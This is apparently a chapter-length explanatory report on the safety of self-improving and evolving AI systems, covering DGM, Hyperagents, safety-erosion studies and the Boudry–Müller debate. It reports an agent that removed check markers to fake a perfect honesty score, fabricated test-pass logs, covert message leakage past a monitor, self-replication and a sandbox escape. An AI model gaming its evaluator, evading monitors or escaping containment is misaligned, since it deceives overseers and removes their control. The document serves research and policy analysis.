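The table below compares the safeguards in AlphaEvolve, the DGM and Hyperagents. "Documented" means a paper or repository describes the measure. "Asserted" means the researchers mention it without explaining how it worked. The AlphaEvolve column is based on the 2025 paper by Novikov and colleagues and Google's later cloud announcement.

| Safeguard | AlphaEvolve | DGM | Hyperagents |
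|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Not mentioned; cloud customers choose where programs run | Documented: isolated environments, using Docker | Documented: Docker containers with a restricted workspace |
| Time and compute limits | Partly documented: early tests screen out weak programs | Documented: a time limit on every execution | Documented: limits on time, memory and computation |
| Network access | Not mentioned | Asserted: "limited" | Documented: no general external access |
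| Frozen model | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Fixed evaluator | Documented: the user writes it | Documented | Documented: final test tasks also withheld |
| Human review | Documented for some deployed results | Asserted, with some inspection of logs and code | Asserted: "maintained throughout all experiments" |
| Records of descent | Partly documented: a database of programs and scores | Documented: full archive of changes | Documented: published logs, including failures |

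A sandbox protects the computer and anything connected to it. The DGM and Hyperagents use Docker, which runs programs in containers that have their own files and limited access to the host machine. If an agent deletes every file it can find, the damage should stay inside the container. Time and memory limits stop an agent stuck in a loop from using up the machine's resources or the budget.

Network limits make it harder for an agent to send data out, copy itself elsewhere or download harmful code. They also protect the scores, because SWE-bench's tasks come from public software projects and an agent with web access could look up the published solutions. The agents still need some network access to reach a language model that another company runs. The first hyperagent's command tool comes with a note that it has no internet access, although it can install common software from a mirror. That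 note only informs the model, and a hyperagent could delete it, so the container has to enforce the restriction.

Freezing the model preserves whatever safety training its developer gave it and limits the run's changes to code that people can read. A fixed evaluator prevents agents from rewriting their scores. Hyperagents adds a final set of tasks that agents never see during evolution. Zhang and colleagues note that this keeps the test answers from leaking but does not stop agents from gaming the tasks used for selection.

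Human review can catch problems that no score measures, but only if it happens at the right time. The DGM paper's abstract lists "human oversight" among its safety precautions, but Zhang and colleagues write in an appendix that the system evaluates proposed changes "without any human intervention". Both statements can be true. The researchers monitored performance and code changes and could stop a run or undo a change afterward, but no one had to approve a new agent before it could become a parent.

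### The public code and its warning

The researchers used these safeguards in their own runs. The DGM's code is public, and Zhang and colleagues warn in the repository that it executes "untrusted, model-generated code". They consider overtly malicious actions highly unlikely with their settings and models, but say the code may still behave destructively because of limits in a model's capability or alignment. They also state that anyone who uses the repository accepts the risk.

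That reassurance covers only the models the researchers used, and the DGM's agents can run on others. A user who connects a newer model gets the same sandbox, but the agent may be much better at escaping it. The DGM paper advises against running the system without a sandbox or using it for security-sensitive work, but the researchers cannot enforce that advice.

The safety discussion in *Hyperagents* is mostly about the future. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They see the central challenge as deciding how much to trust such systems when absolute guarantees and full interpretability may both be unavailable. They also point out that agents copy the biases in their tests. For example, a hyperagent that learns to predict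 which papers a conference accepts will also learn the reviewers' prejudices.

Zhang and colleagues treat the system's fixed parts both as a safeguard and as a limitation to overcome. For future work, they suggest letting the system modify its exploration loop and evaluation, then its execution environment and eventually its hardware. Each step would let the agents edit one of the safeguards in the table.

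### An agent that disabled a check

The clearest failure of a safeguard in these projects came from an attempt to make the DGM more honest. Given a very long prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case, it produced a fake log showing that all the software tests had passed. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read the log and treated its changes as having passed.

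The researchers asked the DGM to stop its agents from inventing tool calls. When an agent really used a tool, its code added special markers to the record, so the same markers in the model's ordinary text meant the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool calls and, if it avoided them completely, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to Claude. The highest possible average was 2.0.

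In 150 iterations, the DGM found two promising agents. One scored 1.67 through real improvements. Its ancestors had become better at detecting invented tool calls, and later versions tried measures such as removing them from the output. The other scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the check relied on, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect invented tool calls even though the underlying fault remained.

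The agent edited only code that it was allowed to edit, so the sandbox was not at fault. The evaluator had not changed either. The researchers had hidden its checking functions from the agents, and had found that cheating was more common when agents could see them. The evaluator was vulnerable because it depended on evidence produced by the agent's own code. The earlier program-repair experiment, in which an evolved program deleted the stored answers, had a similar weakness. A logger outside the agent's control would have closed this particular gap.

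A sandbox limits where code runs, but it doesn't affect which variants selection favors. The DGM is more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, so the agent that disabled the check was more likely to reproduce than the one that left it intact, if both had the same number of children. The shortcut also took fewer steps. If the run had continued without anyone noticing, the cheating agent's descendants would have inherited the disabled check and could have received full marks too.

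Sakana AI credits the record of descent, which shows every change that led to an agent, for catching the problem quickly. The record helped because someone read it, and a perfect score after two edits is an obvious reason to look. A trick that raised the score slightly in one of dozens of agents might go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues report that they found no harmful or malicious behavior in the agents they generated, but warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety could amplify misalignment over generations.

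### Safety before and after self-modification

An agent may also become less safe without cheating. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by comparing agents before and after self-modification. They call an agent "self-evolving" if it updates its own model, memory, tools or workflow. Such an agent need not belong to a population, so the experiments are better evidence about whether safety survives accumulated changes than about whether selection favors unsafe variants.

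Some of the systems retrained their own models. In one called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by trying to solve them. Shao and colleagues used standard collections of harmful requests to test versions built on Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had trained on planning tasks in generated environments. Every model was less safe after self-training.

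To see how this happened, the researchers repeated Absolute-Zero's training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps. The share of safe responses tended to fall as training went on, which suggests that safety eroded gradually rather than in a single update. Some of the Qwen models were base versions, which have not had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so the decline in the Llama model is better evidence that self-training can undo deliberate safety training.

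SEAgent, an AI agent that operates a computer, trained itself to do so better by practicing tasks it chose based on its recent failures. After this training, it carried out the kinds of harmful instructions it used to refuse and clicked on the kinds of phishing websites it used to avoid.

Shao and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to the DGM because the model's weights did not change. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarized useful strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt:

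| | Refused | Harmful request succeeded | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, without strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| After, with strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% | 25.0% |

The strategies came from ordinary software repairs, yet the agent refused far less often. This is strong evidence that freezing a model does not guarantee stable behavior when the text around it changes. The cause is less clear, because a long block of coding advice might make a model more compliant even if no agent had evolved it, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule this out. A third test, with equally long advice written by people, would help.

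The result matters for Hyperagents, whose agents built their own memory files and passed their conclusions on to later generations, and for the DGM, whose agents rewrite their own prompts and workflows. Neither paper's safety section reports a comparable test of whether the final agents still refuse harmful requests.

Another experiment tested whether agents repeat actions that earned good feedback in the past, even when those actions don't suit a new request. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. A service agent whose history linked refunds to good ratings might offer a refund nobody had asked for. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good feedback before.

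Leading models made choices like these in more than 60% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure measures how models react to a misleading record. Real agents may accumulate such records less often. The researchers found similar results when they simulated whole conversations between agents and users.

Agents that created tools and reused them later also introduced potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. When agents searched for tools online, they failed to recognize and reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. Limiting network access would protect against malicious online tools, but not against vulnerabilities in tools the agents create themselves.

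### How selection can favor unsafe changes

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on this subject and explains when a single failure becomes an evolutionary one. Suppose two coding agents each get around a permission check to finish a task. One keeps no record of the trick, so the failure ends with the task. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again. Later models may train on that agent's work and learn the same shortcut. This failure spreads because the agent stored the trick and the evaluator rewarded it.

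The survey proposes a way to measure how much selection contributes. Write q(k) for the share of candidate k among the proposed changes, p(k) for its share after selection, and r(k) for its measured risk. The shift caused by selection is

Σ p(k)·r(k) − Σ q(k)·r(k).

Suppose the system proposes two changes equally often, and they lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time. The average risk is 20%. If the evaluator always picks the second because it solves more tasks, the risk rises to 30%, a shift of 10 percentage points. If it picks the second only 60% of the time, the risk rises to 22%, a shift of 2 points. Calculating this shift requires testing the rejected candidates as well, so researchers need to keep them. The failures in the Hyperagents logs could be useful for this.

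Many of the studies that Gong and colleagues collect demonstrate one part of this process. Retraining can weaken a model's safety even when the new data look harmless. In *Sleeper Agents*, hidden behavior that researchers had trained into a model survived later safety training. *Subliminal Learning* showed that a model can pass on a trait through generated data that contains no mention of that trait. In a 2026 experiment, repeated feedback on their tasks led agents with fixed weights to develop covert ways to communicate. They leaked confidential information despite explicit rules and a monitor that read their messages.

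In their survey, Gong and colleagues caution that several of these studies show failures that could become worse under recursive self-improvement, but don't show that the harm accumulates over many rounds. If two descendants of an agent misbehave in the same way, they may have inherited the fault or may have met the same bad example separately. They recommend starting two identical systems, letting one keep updating while freezing the relevant part of the other, and testing both with the same outside evaluator. Another test is to remove the original bad example and check whether its effects remain in the agent.

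The survey recommends four kinds of control, and the DGM and Hyperagents use some of them. Both limit which parts agents can change and keep records so researchers can trace faults. But they test each new agent for performance before it can reproduce, and approval is automatic. Gong and colleagues want a safety check at that point, and want changes to be approved by something the agents cannot modify. They also warn that removing an unsafe agent may not be enough, because its descendants may have inherited the problem. A repair can also hide a fault from the current tests without eliminating it.

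### Is the loss of safety inevitable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and safety that never declines. They call this the "self-evolution trilemma".

Their model represents human standards of safety as a probability distribution π* over all possible texts, with almost all the probability on safe ones. Θₜ stands for the weights of all the agents after round t. In each round, the agents generate texts, may filter them by their own criteria, and retrain on the result. Isolation means that no new information about human standards enters after the start. A standard theorem of information theory then gives

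I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the human standard. The idea is similar to photocopying a photocopy. The second copy cannot contain more of the original than the first did.

Wang and colleagues also point out that agents train on a limited sample. Suppose an agent gives a certain safety warning once in every 10,000 texts. The chance that a sample of 10,000 texts contains no such warning is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. With 100,000 texts, the chance falls below 0.01%. If the warning is missing, nothing in that round's data directly maintains the behavior, though a neural network may still keep it by generalizing from related examples.

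The inequality shows that information about safety cannot increase in an isolated system, but it allows the information to stay the same. Mutual information is meaningful here only if π* is uncertain, for example if the human standard could have been any of several. If π* is one fixed distribution, both sides are zero and the inequality holds trivially.

The definition of safety is also unusually strict. Wang and colleagues measure it by the divergence

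D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) · log(π*(z) / Pₜ(z)),

where z is a possible text and Pₜ(z) is the probability that the system produces it in round t. This counts any departure from the human distribution as a loss of safety. If the agents stopped using half of the acceptable ways to decline a request, the divergence would become infinite even if they never produced a harmful sentence. A proof that this number rises would not by itself prove that agents become dangerous.

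Isolation in this model restricts what agents can learn about human standards, whereas a sandbox restricts what they can do to the outside world. If researchers ran agents in a sealed container but brought in a new safety test every round, the system would not meet the theorem's conditions.

The DGM and Hyperagents do not fit the model well because their language models' weights are frozen, so the information stored in them cannot decline. The coding agent in Shao and colleagues' memory experiment also had frozen weights, but its refusal rate still fell by 45 percentage points. An agent can therefore keep all the information from its safety training while acting on it less often, which the inequality does not capture.

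Wang and colleagues support their argument with observations of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and with tests of two closed systems. They describe Moltbook agents agreeing on false claims, gradually abandoning their restrictions and falling into repetitive loops. Moltbook is a public website, however, so it is not isolated in the theorem's sense. The observations show that agent communities can fail in these ways, but not that isolation was the cause.

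One paper concludes that self-evolving systems need outside oversight or new ways of preserving safety. Adding a safety test to selection would be one form of oversight that doesn't require a person to read every change. But the test's evidence would have to be collected independently of the agent, since the DGM's agent got a perfect score by changing what the evaluator could see.

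## The dispute over whether evolving AI is dangerous, 2023 to 2026

People can easily delete a single agent that cheats on a test, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). But some researchers fear that evolution will eventually produce AI systems that people cannot delete, because selection favors whatever survives and spreads. Others reply that people decide which AI systems get copied, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies.

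The more common argument that AI could be dangerous relies on instrumental convergence rather than evolution. This is the idea that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources. The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds it strange that people worry more about this than about evolution. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that natural selection is proven to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whereas instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

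### Does competition make AI selfish?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks set out the evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). It has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Cooperation evolves only under certain conditions, and AI development does not meet them.

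Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans, even if no one designs them that way. A single careful developer cannot prevent this, because less careful rivals will build agents that outcompete the safe ones.

A fictional story illustrates how this might happen. Companies give their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". Some companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents have more options and tend to do better, so other companies do the same. After the agents go months without a serious mistake, managers stop checking their work and give them bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. The agents become part of power grids and financial systems, which makes them hard to switch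 off, and eventually they build the next generation of AI.

The first step of this story depends on law enforcement. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company $1 million if nobody notices, but regulators catch one offender in ten, who loses the profit and pays a fine. The shortcut is profitable on average if the fine is below $9 million, since 0.9 × $1 million equals 0.1 × $9 million. Competition favors the lawbreaking agent below that figure and the law-abiding one above it. Hendrycks is right that a market can select for harmful agents, but whether it does depends on how often people detect the harm and what they do about it.

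### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich object that we can infer little about what will evolve from the fact that a population meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which a population is closer to or farther from a textbook case of natural selection. In a textbook case, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents with small random changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Above all, they have some idea in advance of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more intelligent planning guides a process, the less Darwinian it is.

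That is a good reason not to assume that AI will turn out like a wild animal, but it does not make the process weaker. Group-Evolving Agents is less Darwinian than the DGM by this measure because its branches shared their experience, and that sharing made it improve faster.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals. Dogs went through intense selection, but breeders did not let aggressive dogs reproduce, so competition among dogs produced mostly friendly ones. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that control over reproduction distinguishes domestication. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam and choose their own mates. Breeders can also select for aggression, as they did with pit bulls, so the safety of domestication depends on the breeders' aims.

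Companies, regulators and customers in the AI market mostly want obedient, helpful systems. Boudry and Friederich also look at nuclear energy and aviation, and conclude that ruthless competition between companies need not produce the traits that blind selection does. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

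Boudry has also described today's models as obedient to the point of sycophancy, which reveals a weakness in the comparison. Users may prefer a model that flatters them to one that corrects them. Selection would then favor a trait that misleads people, even though people control the models' reproduction.

### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning in PNAS on April 20, 2026. They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. One version of a model might leave more descendants than others because people reuse, fine-tune or merge it more often, as The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains.

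Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this threshold may matter more than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it changes the behavior of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life by releasing oxygen through photosynthesis, without deliberately competing for dominance. A self-replicating AI system could likewise do harm just by using resources that people need.

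Their examples of the breeder scenario, in which people control selection, include Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve instructions for language models. Another is AutoML-Zero, which rediscovered core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations. Their evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from systems such as Tierra. They regard selfish behavior as the default outcome when an ecosystem combines replication, inheritance, variation and selection.

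Tierra is good evidence that selfish replication can arise quickly in very simple software. But its parasites had no drive for power, so it is stronger support for a warning about AI that spreads like a pest than for one about AI that plans to rule.

The PNAS paper places AlphaEvolve and the DGM between the two scenarios, as steps toward self-improving agents, but notes that such work largely remains in sandboxes under human oversight. AlphaEvolve fits this description poorly because it does not edit its own code. The DGM fits better, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry emphasize that it improves its own coding ability along with its benchmark scores. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose those benchmarks and that none of the DGM's agents reproduce on their own in the wild.

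Boudry is right that the DGM is a breeder system. But choosing a benchmark gives people less control than choosing a trait, as was shown when one agent disabled the check for invented tool calls.

Szathmáry is known for the theory of major evolutionary transitions, the rare events in which life reorganizes and gains new forms of inheritance or new kinds of individuals. The PNAS paper suggests that evolvable AI could be another such transition. It also identifies two thresholds that AI has not crossed, because people still maintain the systems and developers' deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution.

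### Selecting for intelligence

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect selection to weaken human control of AI because developers select for intelligence, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping. Thousands of years of breeding plants and animals did not weaken human control, because farmers selected for traits such as milk in cows and sugar in sugar beet, which do not help an organism escape from the farm.

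Boudry replies that engineers have spent decades selecting chess programs for playing strength. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. He believes a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

A coding agent that gets better at finding software flaws also gets better at finding flaws in its sandbox, so selection for this skill weakens one of the barriers around the agent even if the agent isn't trying to escape. Chess programs show that a system can become superhuman at one task without becoming harder to control, but they are a poor guide to coding agents because getting better at chess gives a program no new way to affect the computer it runs on.

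### Why imperfect control selects for escape

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also claim that if people try to stop an evolving system from reproducing and miss some copies, selection will most strongly favor ways around the control, just as antibiotics promote resistant bacteria. This claim does not depend on the system being intelligent.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 self-copying agents can partly evade a scanner. Each round, 1% of ordinary agents and 50% of evasive ones survive the scanner, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate, so the ratio of evasive to ordinary agents grows 50-fold. Evasive agents make up about 0.5% of the population after one round, 20% after two and 93% after three. If a weaker scanner let 50% of ordinary agents and 75% of evasive ones survive, the ratio would grow only 1.5-fold per round, and evasive agents would need 23 rounds to become the majority.

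Charles Ofria's Avida organisms, which evolved to stop replicating whenever he tested them, show that this can happen even when people are in charge.

The claim has limits, because strict control also leaves fewer survivors, and a small population produces fewer new variants. Smallpox vaccination never reached everyone, but the virus died out before a vaccine-resistant strain evolved. Such successes are rare, since Boudry mentions smallpox as the only infectious disease that humans have eradicated, but they show that control does not have to be perfect. Unlike doctors, researchers can also delete the entire evolving population, as long as it stays inside a sandbox.

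Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eliminate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which people use well-behaved AI to hunt feral AI. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that decades of malware have not caused a true catastrophe. But he and Friederich also point out that most computer viruses have no source of variation. The history of malware is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous evolving programs would be, and even weaker evidence for programs that can also write new code for themselves.

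### How fast could AI evolve?

The PNAS paper gives several reasons why AI may not have to wait for useful random mutations, as organisms mostly do. An AI system can pass what it has learned on to its descendants, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance after an early theory of evolution. Developers can merge two models or pass on adapters, which are small sets of added weights. A language model could also work out what it needs to survive, then find the code and add it to itself, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from other species.

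*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model that helps test this claim. Each individual chooses action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. In each generation, only one action succeeds, and it is the same one for everybody. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p*. Only individuals that chose the successful action have offspring.

A lineage grows fastest in the long run if *f* equals *p*. If all its members always chose the more promising action, the first generation in which that action failed would wipe them out. For any other *f*, the growth lost per generation is

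R = p · ln(p/f) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If *p* is 0.7, a lineage with *f* = 0.5 loses 0.082, so a lineage with the ideal *f* = 0.7 typically grows about 8.6% faster per generation. Halving the distance from the ideal, to *f* = 0.6, cuts the loss to 0.022, about a quarter as much.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to adapt after *p* changes:

- In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its inherited *f*, and better-adapted lineages gradually take over. This can take a very long time if the best lineage starts out rare. In the example above, the ideal lineage needs about 56 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, and about 168 if it starts at one in a million.
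- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so the population does not have to wait for a rare lineage to spread.
- In agent-directed evolution, individuals also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. They decide how many variants to try.

When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution is slowest. This supports the claim that AI could adapt in fewer generations than organisms. But the benefit of extra search shrinks quickly. In the most favorable case, trying *n* variants adds roughly 2 ln *n* to the rate of adaptation, so going from 10 variants to 100 doubles the gain, and doubling it again takes 10,000 variants. On hard problems, the gain approaches a fixed ceiling.

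The model measures time in generations, so it doesn't show how long adaptation takes in hours or years. Hendrycks imagines AI systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times per hour. Software can copy and edit code that fast, but testing the result takes longer. The DGM, for example, averaged about one new agent every four hours. A system with quick tests that need little compute could evolve much faster, as could one that skipped testing and selected agents only by whether they survived.

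Boudry and Friederich use the same features, learning and design, to argue that AI evolution is less Darwinian. Both descriptions can be true, because these features speed up adaptation without naturally leading to selfishness. In Lo and Zhao's model, the direction of fast adaptation depends on the evaluator.

If the evaluator rewards individuals for approaching *f* = 0.9 when the true ideal is 0.7, a population that starts at 0.5 improves until it reaches 0.7, then gets worse as it continues toward 0.9. Its score rises throughout. At the end it loses 0.154 per generation, nearly twice as much as at the start. Lo and Zhao prove that trying more variants only brings a population to the wrong target sooner.

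They also find that natural selection can eventually correct such an error, because lineages that serve the wrong target grow more slowly. This offers limited reassurance about the ecosystem scenario, where uncontrolled growth is the danger, because growth counts as success in this model.

### Can careful breeding fail?

In July 2026 PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's argument as a letter, along with a reply from Müller and colleagues. They argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because AI systems are becoming so complex that people can judge them only by their behavior, and behavioral tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

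In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk". But he adds that people bred animals this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their behavior without knowing anything about genes.

Scale makes the risk greater for AI than for dogs, because a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog, while a model's fault is present in every copy. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. If its developer tests it on 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that the test will miss the problem. Once customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day. Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument here, although it applies to every widely used model, whether or not an evolutionary loop produced it.

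### Does deception in trained models count?

The April paper mentions "deceptive competence" and hidden triggers that persist in current models, and argues that people therefore cannot reliably tell which systems are safe. Boudry notes that the passage gives no reference. He thinks most apparent deception comes from language models continuing a story, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write.

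In his later essay, Boudry adds a biological test for deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions, but it deceives in a real sense because genes for those patterns spread when predators fall for them. A deployed language model doesn't meet this test because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry also argues that deception hurts a model's prospects because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

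Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives a system leverage over people. This leverage could help the system gain other abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

Boudry's distinction is useful because a deceptive answer is not by itself evidence of evolution. But when agents evolve in an archive, whether they are copied depends on the evaluator. The DGM agent that disabled its check improved its chance of having descendants by misleading the evaluator. By Boudry's test, this is much closer to the moth than to a chatbot playing a villain. The case involved one agent in a monitored experiment, however, so it does not show honest agents losing out over many generations. Retraining also protects less than he suggests, because developers can select only against the deception they notice.

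### How near is uncontrolled replication?

Müller and colleagues' strongest evidence that the danger is close comes from two papers on AI self-replication. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that models replicated without an explicit prompt. *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026) reports that models made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting flaws in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario.

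In their April paper, they had written that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. The two statements are compatible if "full" includes finding computing power and continuing to run without help. Evolution in the wild would also require copies that differ in ways their descendants inherit. An agent that can break into a computer and edit its own code has the abilities needed for both replication and heritable variation, but neither of the cited results shows a population of changed copies competing.

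A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had already broken out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident undermines Boudry's description of AI systems as waiting passively for instructions, and it shows that a sandbox can fail during an ordinary test. But the reader described an escape without any altered descendants, so the incident is not an example of evolution.

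The two sides also argued about a comparison with COVID-19. The April paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say they meant that people already knew how such diseases emerge and could have regulated those routes better. The comparison is not evidence about how soon feral AI might appear.

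### What does precaution justify?

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. They add that they and Hendrycks reached similar conclusions from different backgrounds. However, their paper draws on Hendrycks's argument, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

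Boudry objects that the principle counts a technology's dangers but not its benefits. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear energy, which led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and for pauses in the use of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify a special rule, but doubts that machine learning experts alone can judge whether AI will develop its own goals.

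The Rio wording requires measures to be cost-effective, so the case for each restriction depends on its cost. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restrictions at several points in the evolutionary loop. People would have to approve any action an AI system takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would record the origins of adapters and merged models, which carry inherited traits, and have them reviewed. Routine testing would make deception a disadvantage. They also call for licensing, staged releases, audits and ways to override a system. Rana and Singh support the general approach but say regulators first need measurable thresholds.

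Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, even though he thinks the danger is further off. Such a ban would restrict little legitimate work, because few legitimate products need to copy themselves onto other people's computers. "Absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI would restrict far more. Anyone can download, alter and share a model with public weights, so such control would mean supervising or ending that practice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see open-weight communities as a kind of ecosystem, because thousands of users select for different things. Boudry compares these communities to medieval farmers and dog owners, who still did the selecting even without a central plan.

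Researchers who study open-ended systems have mostly called for safety research instead of a ban. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, and treated safety as something to build into such systems. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is more cautious. It would delay deployment until researchers can keep these systems under control, but would still allow evolutionary loops in the laboratory.

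## Proposed bans and their wording, 2024 to 2026

Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want to ban certain AI work even in the laboratory. Their proposals range from a short statement of principle to a bill with long prison sentences. None had become law by early December 2026.

### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024 with five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Under one red line, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The other four concern seeking power, helping people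 build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about these dangers.

The statement has no legal force and does not define its main terms. Because it uses the words "be able to", a system that could copy itself would cross the line even if it had never done so. The statement sets no minimum for "improve", so the word could cover an agent that saves a note about how to do a task better next time.

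It is also unclear how often a person must approve. Suppose a researcher starts a program that makes 1,000 altered copies of an agent overnight. The program can run unattended if one approval covers the whole run, but approving every copy separately, at one minute each, would take a person nearly 17 hours. The word "assistance" favors the stricter reading, because a researcher who is away during the run is not obviously assisting with each copy.

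### "No AIs improving AIs"

In October 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for policymakers. In the first phase, countries would pass laws to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. The third phase is to develop the science needed to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

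The first phase sets four conditions:

- no AIs improving AIs
- no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment
- no unbounded AIs
- a limit on general intelligence, so that AI systems cannot become superhuman at general tasks.

An AI is unbounded in this sense if its developers cannot justify, before they run it, claims about what it will and won't be able to do. A finished model that never changes is not open-ended, but it is unbounded if its abilities surprise its developers. An open-ended process would probably be unbounded too, since it is supposed to keep producing results that nobody foresaw.

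Taken literally, the ban on AIs improving AIs would cover much ordinary software. For example, programmers use automatic tools to find errors in AI code, and some of those tools could count as AI. The plan therefore limits the ban to "found systems", meaning AI systems that people find through mathematical optimization instead of writing by hand. A neural network is a found system because training searches for its weights, but a chess program with hand-written rules is not.

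An early critic of the plan thought the condition should be dropped, arguing that it adds little protection to the other three and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The plan's authors answered that the definition of found systems greatly reduces the burden, because the rule leaves most software alone and affects only a very small share of AI activity. The critic replied that the burden would still be heavy, because nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, runs on weights found by optimization.

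Each side is right about part of the rule's effect. The definition does cover ChatGPT, but the rule would only forbid engineers from using it to improve its successor. Customers could still ask it for recipes, so most users would notice little at first. AI developers would lose a tool they use throughout their work, and customers would eventually see slower progress.

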